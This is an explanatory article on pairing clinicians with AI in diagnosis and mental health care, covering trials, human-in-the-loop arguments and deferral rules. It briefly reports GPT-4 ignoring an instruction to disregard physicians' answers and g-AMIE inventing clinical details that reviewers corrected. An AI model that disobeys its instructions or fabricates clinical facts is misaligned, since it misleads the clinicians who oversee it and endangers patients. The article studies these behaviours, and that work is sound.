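On average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. Two tasks from one of the pooled papers, by Cabrera and colleagues, show that the result can go either way even when the AI is equally accurate. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people scored 55%, and the pair scored 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the pair scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This is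 plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

Results varied widely around the averages, and many participants were crowdworkers or students doing unfamiliar tasks. The loss appeared only in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options. For tasks such as writing, the estimated effect was positive, but too uncertain to rule out no effect. Assessment is a decision task, so the loss is the more relevant finding.

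Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical study, people worked through 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions with feedback. In those conditions, person and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17).

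Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the interval for the gap between them, from −0.01 to 0.69, just includes zero. The contrast was sharper among studies in which the AI also explained its answers, but only 24 effects came from studies with both explanations and feedback. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways. The re-analysis is a good reason to run that experiment, but it does not yet justify expecting feedback to make a pairing work.

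Some experimental evidence suggests that people can learn from working with an AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports a cancer-diagnosis experiment that varied whether participants had AI help while training, while doing the task, or both. Compared with people who never had AI help, those who had it only in training scored about 3 percentage points higher when they later did the task without it, and those who had it throughout scored about 13 points higher. Both comparisons are with unaided people, so they measure augmentation.

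In mental health care, though, good feedback is hard to get, because clinicians seldom hear about missed cases and a one-year prediction takes a year to check.

### Doctors with language models

Results are similar in studies confined to health care. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 such studies and found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a broader review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits, but researchers usually measured these on short-term tasks and seldom tracked what happened to patients.

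There is much less evidence on language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found 10 that met their criteria. Only two could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy, and the result was compatible with almost anything from a very large loss to a very large gain. In two others, which scored diagnosis and management together, clinicians with AI scored about 5 percentage points higher than clinicians alone, but the expected effect in a new setting ranged from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always outperform it.

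In the best-known trial in this field, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts, or they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, tried a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration.

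Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, got a much better result by combining physicians' and AI diagnoses with a formula instead of asking physicians to judge the AI. They took 2,133 written cases and more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had already made on an online platform. Five language models diagnosed the same cases: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral Large. The formula gave each diagnosis more points the higher it ranked on a list, weighted the points by the source's accuracy on other cases, and added them up.

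Adding a single physician improved all five models, although four of them were better than the average physician. The physician helped because each model left the correct diagnosis off its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and in roughly a third of those an individual physician had listed it. The formula also works better because diagnosis is open-ended: with tens of thousands of disorders to choose from, wrong answers tend to differ, so agreement is evidence that a diagnosis is correct. In a yes-or-no case, two parties who are both wrong always give the same answer, so a vote between them can't reveal the error.

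This method is close to the one Meehl's evidence would suggest, in which people contribute judgements but a formula combines them. It also has the two things that Peng and colleagues say calibration lacks, since the physicians had not seen the models' answers and the weights came from past performance. But nobody acted on the combined diagnoses, and a physician who received one as advice might reject it as readily as any other output.

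### Why a stronger AI makes it harder

Suppose the AI in the first example improves from 85% to 95% while the clinician stays at 75%. With independent errors, they now disagree on 2,750 cases, and the AI is right in 86% of them. The clinician can add at most 3.75 percentage points to the AI's score, compared with 11.25 before, and reaching that maximum requires finding all 375 AI mistakes among the 2,750 disagreements.

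If the clinician still accepts 34% of correct advice and rejects 80% of wrong advice, a ten-point improvement in the AI raises the pair's score only from 80% to 82%. The pair is now 13 points behind the AI alone. To benefit from a better AI, the clinician would have to change how often they defer to it. Even the formula that Zöller and colleagues used, which pride could not affect, added least to the best of the five models.

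Models have improved faster than the evidence about pairing them with people. Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments ended in mid-2023, and both Goh and colleagues and Zöller and colleagues used models that their makers have since replaced. The more recent *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) gave physicians a diagnostic agent built on a language model. On extremely rare diseases, physicians whose unaided scores varied widely all scored between 47% and 50% with the agent's help. The weaker physicians benefited greatly, but scores would also converge if everyone largely copied the agent, in which case the physicians would be adding little.

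Some doctors now argue for leaving the person out. In August 2026, Emanuel and colleagues wrote in *JAMA* that AI alone will probably soon outperform physicians, with or without AI, at five tasks, including taking a history and choosing tests. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), their evidence included OpenAI's o3 model, which ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internists did so in 16% of a subset of those cases. They made an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The comparison with o3 also does not show how well physicians would have done with the model's help.

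### What a written case leaves out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases (vignettes) or simulated encounters. A vignette supplies the patient's answers, the examination findings and whichever other facts its writer chose to include. In a real assessment, much of the skill is in getting those facts. A clinician on the phone may notice that a man answers slowly, that he sounds drunk at ten in the morning, or that he stops talking when his wife comes in. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in the journal BMJ Digital Health & AI, accepts that AI alone can beat people who have access to it on complex reasoning tasks, but argues that such studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

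The objection is especially strong when testing for complementarity. A vignette gives person and AI the same information, which removes one of the main reasons to expect their errors to differ. If the invented clinic tested its clinicians on written questionnaires and records, the test would leave out the phone call, the part of the job that the AI does not do.

Still, extra information does not guarantee better decisions. It rarely helped clinicians beat the formula in the studies that Grove and Meehl counted. An AI that interviews patients itself would also narrow the clinician's advantage. And vignettes can overstate the benefit of pairing clinicians with AI as well as understate it. Zöller and colleagues think the gains they measured are probably an upper bound, because the platform's editors may have left out the straightforward cases that are common in daily practice.

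### Testing it at the clinic

To find out whether a clinician and the AI together do better than either alone, the clinic has to test the pairing on its own patients. A clinician would phone each adult in the test, record a judgement, then see the AI's output and record a final decision. A second clinician, who knows none of these answers, would carry out a full diagnostic interview as the reference standard. This avoids the problem in Wittman's study, where staff helped to mark their own predictions. The test has to include a random sample of adults whom the AI did not flag, to show whether a clinician would have caught the cases it missed.

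The clinic should then compare how much harm is done by the errors of the AI alone, the clinicians alone and the two together, weighing misses against false alarms by the ratio it chose when it set the threshold. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a clinician who corrects ten of the AI's false alarms but wrongly dismisses one depressed adult it had flagged reduces the number of errors but increases the total harm.

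If the clinicians and AI together beat the clinicians alone but not the AI alone, the clinic may still want to keep using them together. The law or the clinic's own principles may rule out letting the AI decide alone, and then the relevant comparison is with clinicians who have no AI. The shortfall against the AI is still worth knowing, because it is one disadvantage of having a person decide.

A small test will not settle whether clinicians and AI together are more accurate than the AI alone. Suppose clinicians overrule the AI in 100 of 1,000 cases and are right in 60 of them. The pair is then two percentage points more accurate than the AI alone. But if the clinicians could not spot the AI's mistakes and each override had an even chance of being right, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 6% of the time. With 3,000 cases and the same proportions, it would occur less than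 0.1% of the time.

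## Choosing which part the person does

At the invented clinic, the AI picks out the adults and a clinician phones them, which is only one way to divide the work. The same clinician and the same AI can get different results depending on which of them judges first, which cases each of them sees, and whether the clinician speaks to the patient at all. The main arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Steps |
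| --- | --- |
| AI as second opinion | The clinician judges, sees the AI's answer, then decides |
| AI as first opinion | The AI judges, and the clinician sees its answer before deciding |
| Sorting by risk | The AI scores every case, and people read some once and others twice |
| Draft and approval | The AI interviews the patient and drafts a plan, which a clinician edits, approves or rejects |
| Action until a trigger | The AI handles the case itself unless something prompts it to call a person |

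### Who judges first

A clinician who gives an opinion before seeing the AI's has to do the whole assessment, so the AI's opinion saves no time. This order does keep the clinician's judgement independent, and it leaves a record of how often the two disagree. If the AI goes first, the clinician can start from its answer, which may be quicker. But people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring, so the clinician may never think of a diagnosis that the AI left out.

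In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders. They gave 70 US physicians the same written cases that Goh and colleagues had used, but this time they instructed GPT-4 to collaborate. It analysed the case, set its diagnoses beside the physician's, pointed out where they disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

| | Average score |
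| --- | --- |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's own answers before they saw the AI's. Their rise to 82% therefore includes anything they would have gained from looking at the case again. The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10. But the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher (95% interval 1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

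Anchoring probably helped in this trial because the AI was better than the unaided physicians, so a physician who stayed close to its answer would usually do better. With a weaker AI, anchoring would do harm. Second opinions sometimes did harm too. After physicians saw the AI's answer, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

The AI was also prone to anchoring. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases, compared with 3% of cases in which the AI had gone first. Everett and colleagues had told the model to disregard the physician's answer, but it did not always do so. A clinician who mistakes this repetition for independent agreement will be too confident. To prevent this, a service can have the AI record its answer before anyone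 enters the clinician's.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement, although neither order beat the AI alone. They do so because Goh and colleagues found almost no improvement with ordinary GPT-4, which did about as well on its own in both trials. But the physicians' experience with AI may explain part of the difference, since 32% of those in the earlier trial were using generative AI for the first time, against 8% in the later one.

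Using the AI for a second opinion suits serious decisions for which a clinician would do a full assessment anyway, such as whether to admit someone to hospital. Putting the AI first suits work it has been shown to do better than the clinician. Speed is a weaker reason to put the AI first. Physicians in the AI-first group took about ten and a half minutes per case and the others took about eleven and a half, a difference that could be due to chance.

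The clinic cannot easily get an independent second opinion, because a clinician who phones a flagged adult already knows what the AI concluded, even without seeing the score. Adding a few unflagged adults to the list would not hide this, since if 50 of the 700 calls went to them, 93% of the people on the list would still be flagged.

### Sorting cases between readers

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI scored the mammograms of about 53,000 women from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. A similar number of women had the usual two readings without AI.

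The hardest test for such a programme is how many interval cancers follow, meaning cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
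| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the arrangement passed. But that range includes no difference, so the trial did not establish the 12% cut in AusDoc's headline. The gain in sensitivity is better supported. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

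The trial changed both the number of readers and the help each reader had, so it cannot show which change raised the sensitivity. Sorting may make a cancer with a low score easier to miss, because it gets one reader instead of two, and a radiologist who knows the score may look less carefully. The arrangement suits services that already have two readers, many similar cases, and feedback within a couple of years on what they missed, but few mental health services have any of these.

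In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, radiologists did not read the roughly two-thirds of mammograms that AI classed as low-risk, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. They therefore could not catch any cancers the AI had missed in that group. With AI, the programme found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but it also called back about 15% more women for further tests.

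The invented clinic's arrangement is closer to the Spanish one, since no clinician looks at the 8,600 adults the AI leaves unflagged. To copy the single human reading that reassured Swedish women in MASAI, someone would have to read these adults' questionnaires and records too. At two minutes each, this would take 287 of the clinic's 350 hours. Even if the reader spotted half of the 50 depressed adults in that group, each would take more than 11 hours to find. Phoning more of the adults already flagged would be a better use of the time, since the clinic could find a depressed adult for about every five hours of calls.

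### Giving each case to one party

Having a person and an AI work together on every case may be a mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, and compared their answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

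The radiologists did not ignore the AI. Their estimates moved towards it, but in the wrong way. Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist updates with an equation:

new log-odds = d × own log-odds + b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio

An ideal reasoner would set both weights to 1, but would count only the AI's evidence that was new. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for their own view and 0.26 for the AI's. They also behaved as if all of the AI's evidence was new, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray.

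Suppose a radiologist gives a patient a 20% probability of having a lung abnormality, and the AI's output multiplies the odds by 9. If the output reflects something the radiologist missed, the probability should rise to 69%. If it reflects only the shadow the radiologist already saw, the probability should stay at 20%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would end up at 34% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second. In the experiment, these errors cancelled out. The AI's output helped when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong, and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

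Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's score and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. If a missed finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As misses become more costly, radiologists should take up to 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's output. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should decide many more cases with the AI's help, so better training could change this conclusion. More elaborate routing rules also predict which cases the person is likely to get wrong.

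The AI in these experiments was an image classifier from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for generative AI. Radiologists couldn't ask the classifier what its probabilities were based on, whereas the physicians in Everett and colleagues' study could question GPT-4. How cases are assigned may also change how people work. A radiologist who receives only the cases that the AI found difficult will soon notice, and may start to expect disease in every case.

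Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, told the Radiological Society of North America in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that radiologists are "stuck in the worst of both worlds" because they don't fully trust AI but can't ignore it. He and the cardiologist Eric Topol favour allocating some cases to AI, some to radiologists and the rest to both, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. They also suggest splitting the work within a case, with the AI either compiling the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan or writing the report afterwards. Splitting the work within a case would be easier for a mental health service to adopt, because it does not require letting an AI decide a case alone.

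### The AI interviews and a clinician approves

Google has tested an arrangement in which the AI does most of the work the patient sees. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a system called g-AMIE interviewed patients by text. It could ask questions but was not supposed to give individual medical advice, and a separate component checked each reply before the patient saw it. The system then drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and plan. A physician could read the whole conversation, edit the drafts, and either send the message or arrange to speak to the patient.

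Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same ban on advice.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning symptoms covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 82% | 53% | 63% |
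| Message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |

Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. The comparison with human interviewers probably underrates them, because they had no training in text consultations or in withholding advice. Doctors normally learn to diagnose while they take a history.

When physicians reviewed g-AMIE's work for approval, their edits improved its diagnoses in only 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. However, the physicians consistently corrected details the system had invented, and they often added tests or advice to seek more urgent care. The main benefit of approval may therefore be that it stops particular dangerous errors and leaves a licensed person accountable, although the independent raters may also have disagreed with the physicians about what a good note contains.

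Approval is worst at catching omissions. A reviewer can check the draft against the conversation, but if the AI never asked about drinking, nothing in the conversation will show that drinking is a problem. A long, fluent draft also takes effort to check, and a busy reviewer may sign it without checking.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a related version of AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston primary care clinic. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed in danger. No physician had to stop a chat, which is encouraging, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of needed stops could still be as high as about 3%. Live supervision also saves no time, since a physician has to watch the whole chat.

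Each patient then had an ordinary appointment, and the clinic sent the clinician the transcript and a summary beforehand. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to review either. This did limited harm because they were about to see the patient themselves. If their only job had been to approve a draft, the same lack of time would have forced them to either delay or approve it unread.

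The study excluded people with mental health complaints because no one had validated AMIE for them. One such patient still took part because the clinic's records listed a different reason for the visit from the one the patient really wanted to discuss.

A more cautious version for psychiatry keeps the clinician's interview. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (2026) describes PhippsBot, a chatbot still in development that would question new patients by text and write a report for the psychiatrist to read before meeting them. Intake interviews can take several hours, so this could save time, and the psychiatrist could still notice a hesitation or contradiction that the chat missed. Approval without meeting the patient is better suited to minor problems, where the chat is likely to contain everything the reviewer needs.

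### The AI acts until a trigger calls a person

An AI that acts alone until something triggers a clinician's review saves the most time, because clinicians never see the routine cases. Legion Health's planned prescription renewals would eventually work this way, and the triggers would include suicidality, mania, severe side effects and pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce also bars the AI from renewing controlled drugs or changing a dose.

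The typical error is to miss a problem without any sign that it was missed. For example, a patient who is becoming manic may feel better than ever and answer every question accordingly.

Legion must reach agreement rates above 98% and then 99%, but an AI could meet both targets without catching any dangerous requests. If 1 request in 200 ought to go to a clinician, an AI that approved every request would still agree with the reviewers 99.5% of the time. The share of dangerous requests the AI catches matters more, but the first 250 cases would contain only one or two of them. Utah could measure this share better by adding simulated patients with warning signs.

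The arrangement suits frequent, narrow decisions that are easy to reverse and whose failures are discovered quickly. Renewing an antidepressant for a stable patient meets most of these conditions. Utah has already moved towards broader uses. In October it approved three more pilots that could lead to AI providing care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

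### Whether a person must always be present

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* asked several experts whether there must always be a human in the loop. They considered therapy as well as assessment, and their answers differ mainly in what evidence, if any, would justify removing the human.

Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist, says a person must always be involved. He argues that AI cannot evaluate its own workings without bias, so outside human experts have to assess the outcomes. This is a good argument for independent evaluation, but outsiders can evaluate a system without reviewing each case. He also says that no study of real outcomes has shown AI to be safe and effective in mental health care, and cites research in which models that passed multiple-choice tests did badly in medical conversations. Brodeur and colleagues have since found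 that AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses for real patients were about as good as the physicians', though its treatment plans were less practical. Because such evidence can change, a gap in it is a better reason to require a person for now than to require one always.

A stronger case for "always" would be that human contact is part of the treatment. Ruan, Hu and ShangGuan (2026), in *The Augmented Clinician as a Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Mental Healthcare*, argue that AI should take over data and paperwork so that clinicians have more time for empathy, judgement and the relationship with the patient. This is a reason to give patients contact with a clinician, but having a human in the loop does not guarantee that contact. A doctor could approve an AI's draft from another building and have no relationship with the patient. The argument also applies more to therapy than to scoring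 a questionnaire.

Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, thinks a person should stay in the loop for now, with less oversight as the evidence of safety improves. Among people with depression who used Therabot, symptoms fell by an average of 51%, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). But *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses. The 106 users sent more than 26,000 messages, so staff intervened about once per thousand messages, or roughly once for every four users.

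These numbers support Jacobson's caution, since the good results came from a chatbot supervised by staff. They do not show how many of the 28 incidents would have ended badly without staff. Supervised trials can hide this because someone always steps in. Researchers could still learn a good deal by recording what the AI was about to do at each point and having independent clinicians judge it.

The law professor Hank Greely would require a person until there is solid evidence that AI alone works at least as well as AI with a person, and puts the burden of proof on those promoting it. The comparison should be with actual human care, which is often poor, and not with perfection. Greely also allows that people might make the results worse, which fits the many experiments in which AI alone beat the pair. (People would still decide whether and how to use AI at all.)

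This standard is fair, but it is very hard to meet when the harm is rare. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in an event that affected fewer than 2 in 1,000. A trial that could rule out a similar increase in suicides would probably have to be at least as large in most patient groups. Greely's comparison also assumes that a clinician is available. For someone facing a year on a waiting list, the alternative to AI alone may be no care, and AI alone could be much better than no care even if it is somewhat worse than supervised AI.

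The psychiatrist Daniel Barron thinks the division should depend on the task. AI could book appointments or give standard sleep advice on its own, while a definitive diagnosis needs substantial human oversight. Barron would define each task, then compare the AI with people doing the same job. This approach is the most useful for someone designing a service, because they can set a different rule for each step. But patients don't always keep to the task. Someone who asks for sleep advice may mention that they have stopped wanting to wake up, much as one of the Boston patients turned out to have come about something else. Even low-risk tasks therefore need a way to reach a person.

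Barron suggests, as one example, that AI might scan data from wearable devices by itself and flag troubling patterns for human review. This is also riskier than it sounds, because no person would see the patterns the AI missed, as with the clinic's unflagged adults.

The psychologist Robert Levenson asks whether an AI should always be in the loop, reversing the usual question about humans. People get tired and distracted, and therapists rarely have anyone check their work after training. An AI could review recordings of therapy sessions for signs of suicide risk that the therapist missed. Levenson also wants policymakers to compare how often terrible events happen under human and AI care, instead of reacting to individual cases.

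MASAI gives this idea some support, since radiologists with AI found more cancers without more false alarms. But Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest it doesn't always hold, because the same kind of help made radiologists worse on some X-rays. The idea is even harder to apply when the event is rare. Suppose an AI with 90% sensitivity and specificity reviewed 10,000 sessions, and therapists had missed serious risk in 50 of them. It would flag 45 of those sessions and 995 others. A supervisor who spent ten minutes on each flag would need 173 hours, or nearly four hours for each missed risk the AI caught.

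## Routing each case to the model or to a person

The invented clinic's threshold is a deferral rule, which determines whether a system decides a case itself or passes it to a person. The clinic's rule depends only on the AI's score. A more careful rule also accounts for how well the clinician would do, because passing a case to the clinician does no good if the clinician is more likely than the AI to get it wrong.

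### Letting the model abstain

The simplest deferral rules let a model decline to answer when it is unsure, which researchers call a reject option. The idea goes back to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). In what became known as Chow's rule, a wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs a fixed amount, c. The model should answer only if its chance of being wrong is below c. For a yes-or-no question where p is the probability of "yes", the model should:

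- answer "yes" if p > 1 − c
- answer "no" if p < c
- otherwise abstain.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example, where c is the penalty for abstaining and a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. With that value, an AI screening adults for depression would answer "depressed" when the estimated probability is above 80% and "not depressed" when it is below 20%, and would refer everyone in between to a person. For an adult at 70%, the answer "depressed" would be wrong 30% of the time, for an average penalty of 0.3, so the penalty for abstaining is lower. If c is 0.5 or more, the model should never abstain, because its best guess on a yes-or-no question is wrong at most half the time.

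Few clinics could say what c should be. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two ways to avoid choosing it. A clinic can set a maximum error rate and let the model answer as many cases as it can within that limit, or it can fix the share of cases the model must answer and minimise its errors on them. The second method suits a clinic that has only 350 hours for calls, but like an alert budget, it still implies a value for c without stating it.

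Chow's rule also requires the model's probabilities to be exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. How much this matters depends on why the model should abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. In an ambiguous case, similar patients had different outcomes, and a good model will give a middling probability. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data, such as a questionnaire from a refugee who answered through an interpreter. The model may give such a case a probability of 2% or 98% for no good reason, so the system needs a separate check on how closely each case resembles the training data.

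### Comparing the model with the reviewer

A fixed cost of abstaining implies that the reviewer is equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed an alternative called learning to defer, in which the system also estimates how likely the reviewer is to be wrong. They prove that the reject option is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss never varies. In the version set out by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the system should pass on a case when

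model's expected error > reviewer's expected error + cost of review

Suppose the cost of review is 0.02, which means that the clinic would accept two extra errors to save 100 reviews. Three cases then come out as follows:

| Model's error | Reviewer's error | Reviewer's error plus cost | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.17 | Model |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | Reviewer |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 | Model |

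In the last case the model is close to guessing, and Chow's rule would pass the case on unless c were at least 0.40. But the reviewer would do even worse, so uncertainty alone is no reason to defer. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, it may be better for the model to answer despite its uncertainty.

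Few patients would be happy with either answer, though, and a 40% chance of error is a reason to look for a third option, such as a full diagnostic interview. If the interview is wrong 10% of the time and has a cost equivalent to 0.15, its total is 0.25, which is lower than for either the model or the reviewer. The same rule works with any number of options, since the case goes to whichever has the lowest sum of error and cost.

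An interview can improve a one-year prediction of suicide much less, because some of the missing information does not exist yet. Here, it makes more sense to ask what help the person needs now than to pass the prediction from the model to a human assessor.

### When one error is worse than the other

The rule so far weights all errors equally, but the clinic considers a miss 19 times as bad as a needless phone call, so it has to compare expected harms instead of error rates. Suppose the AI gives an adult a 10% probability of depression, and a clinician on the phone would misjudge 10% of such adults, whether or not they were depressed. On error rates alone, the AI should close the case, because the clinician is no more accurate and needs half an hour.

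Now suppose sending a well adult for a full diagnostic assessment is four times as bad as making a needless call, and the assessment is always right.

| Action | Expected harm |
| --- | --- |
| Close the case | 0.10 × 19 = 1.90 |
| Phone the adult | 0.90 (needless call) + 0.19 (miss) + 0.36 (needless assessment) = 1.45 |
| Book a full assessment without phoning | 0.90 × 4 = 3.60 |

Phoning does the least harm. With these figures, the clinic should close cases below about 7.6%, phone adults between 7.6% and 58%, and book an assessment straight away for anyone above 58%. The lower threshold was 5% for a clinician who is always right. It is higher here because a fallible clinician's call prevents fewer misses and leads to some needless assessments.

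*MOBA* (2019) points out that such a rule requires knowing all the costs, including the cost of review. If the clinic's managers can agree only on how bad each error is, they can fix the share of cases that clinicians will review and choose the two thresholds that lead to the least harm within that share.

### Training the model and the router

The router decides whether the AI or a person takes each case. To train it, a developer needs past cases with records of the information the AI had, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer. Some of these must be cases that the AI would normally keep, or the router cannot learn how well a person would have done on them. The clinic's ordinary records cover only flagged adults, but its test of the pairing would add some who were not flagged.

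The most direct method is to train two models separately, one to predict the truth and the other to predict whether the reviewer will be right. Each case then goes to the first model or the reviewer, whichever is more likely to be correct. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* and found that better case-by-case estimates of model and reviewer error could produce significant gains.

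Mozannar and Sontag object that a model trained separately cannot adapt to the reviewer's strengths. Suppose reviewers are always right about the larger of two groups of patients. A simple model trained to fit both groups may predict badly for both, when it could have predicted well for the smaller group if the larger one had been left to the reviewers.

Their solution is to train a single model that has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer". For each past case, training reduces

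loss = −log P(true answer) − r × log P(defer)

where r is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the model for favouring the true answer. The second rewards it for favouring "defer", but only on cases the reviewer got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, at the minimum of this loss, "defer" gets the highest score where the reviewer is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. Developers can add a cost of review.

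In 200 simulated datasets built like the two-group example, joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average. On a set of real tweets that people had labelled for hate speech, with a simulated reviewer, the two methods did about equally well (92.9% and 92.4%). Joint training therefore seems most useful when the model is too simple, or has too little data, to learn every kind of case.

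Routing can also make a system less fair. In the same experiment with tweets, the classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 23 percentage points higher for African American English than for other tweets. The simulated reviewer had a gap of only 3 points. When the researchers combined the two by separate training, the gap was 45 points, nearly double the classifier's own. With a reviewer who made more mistakes on the other tweets, the combined system's gap fell to 15 points. A service has to check the fairness of the final decisions, because it cannot infer this from the model and the reviewer separately.

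A router can also reduce the harm from a decision-maker who is less accurate on some cases than on others. Madras and colleagues simulated a decision-maker predicting whether defendants would reoffend, then reversed 30% of the simulated answers about younger defendants. The router learned to send the decision-maker more cases involving older defendants and fewer involving younger ones. The combination was more accurate than the model alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model.

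### When there are few reviewer judgements

Clinicians' time is expensive, so most services will have far more past cases than clinicians' answers. Mozannar and Sontag tested one way to make up for missing answers, using small photographs of animals and vehicles. They trained a model on 5,000 images with human answers to predict when a typical person would be wrong, used its predictions to fill in the missing judgements for another 50,000 images, and then trained the router on both sets.

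| | Accuracy | Share passed to the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Router trained with filled-in judgements | 96.3% | 48% |
| Separate training | 95.1% | 21% |
| Person alone | 95.2% | 100% |

The filled-in judgements helped, but the better router also sent more than twice as many images to reviewers. A service short of reviewers might prefer the less accurate system. A fairer comparison would have given both routers the same number of reviews.

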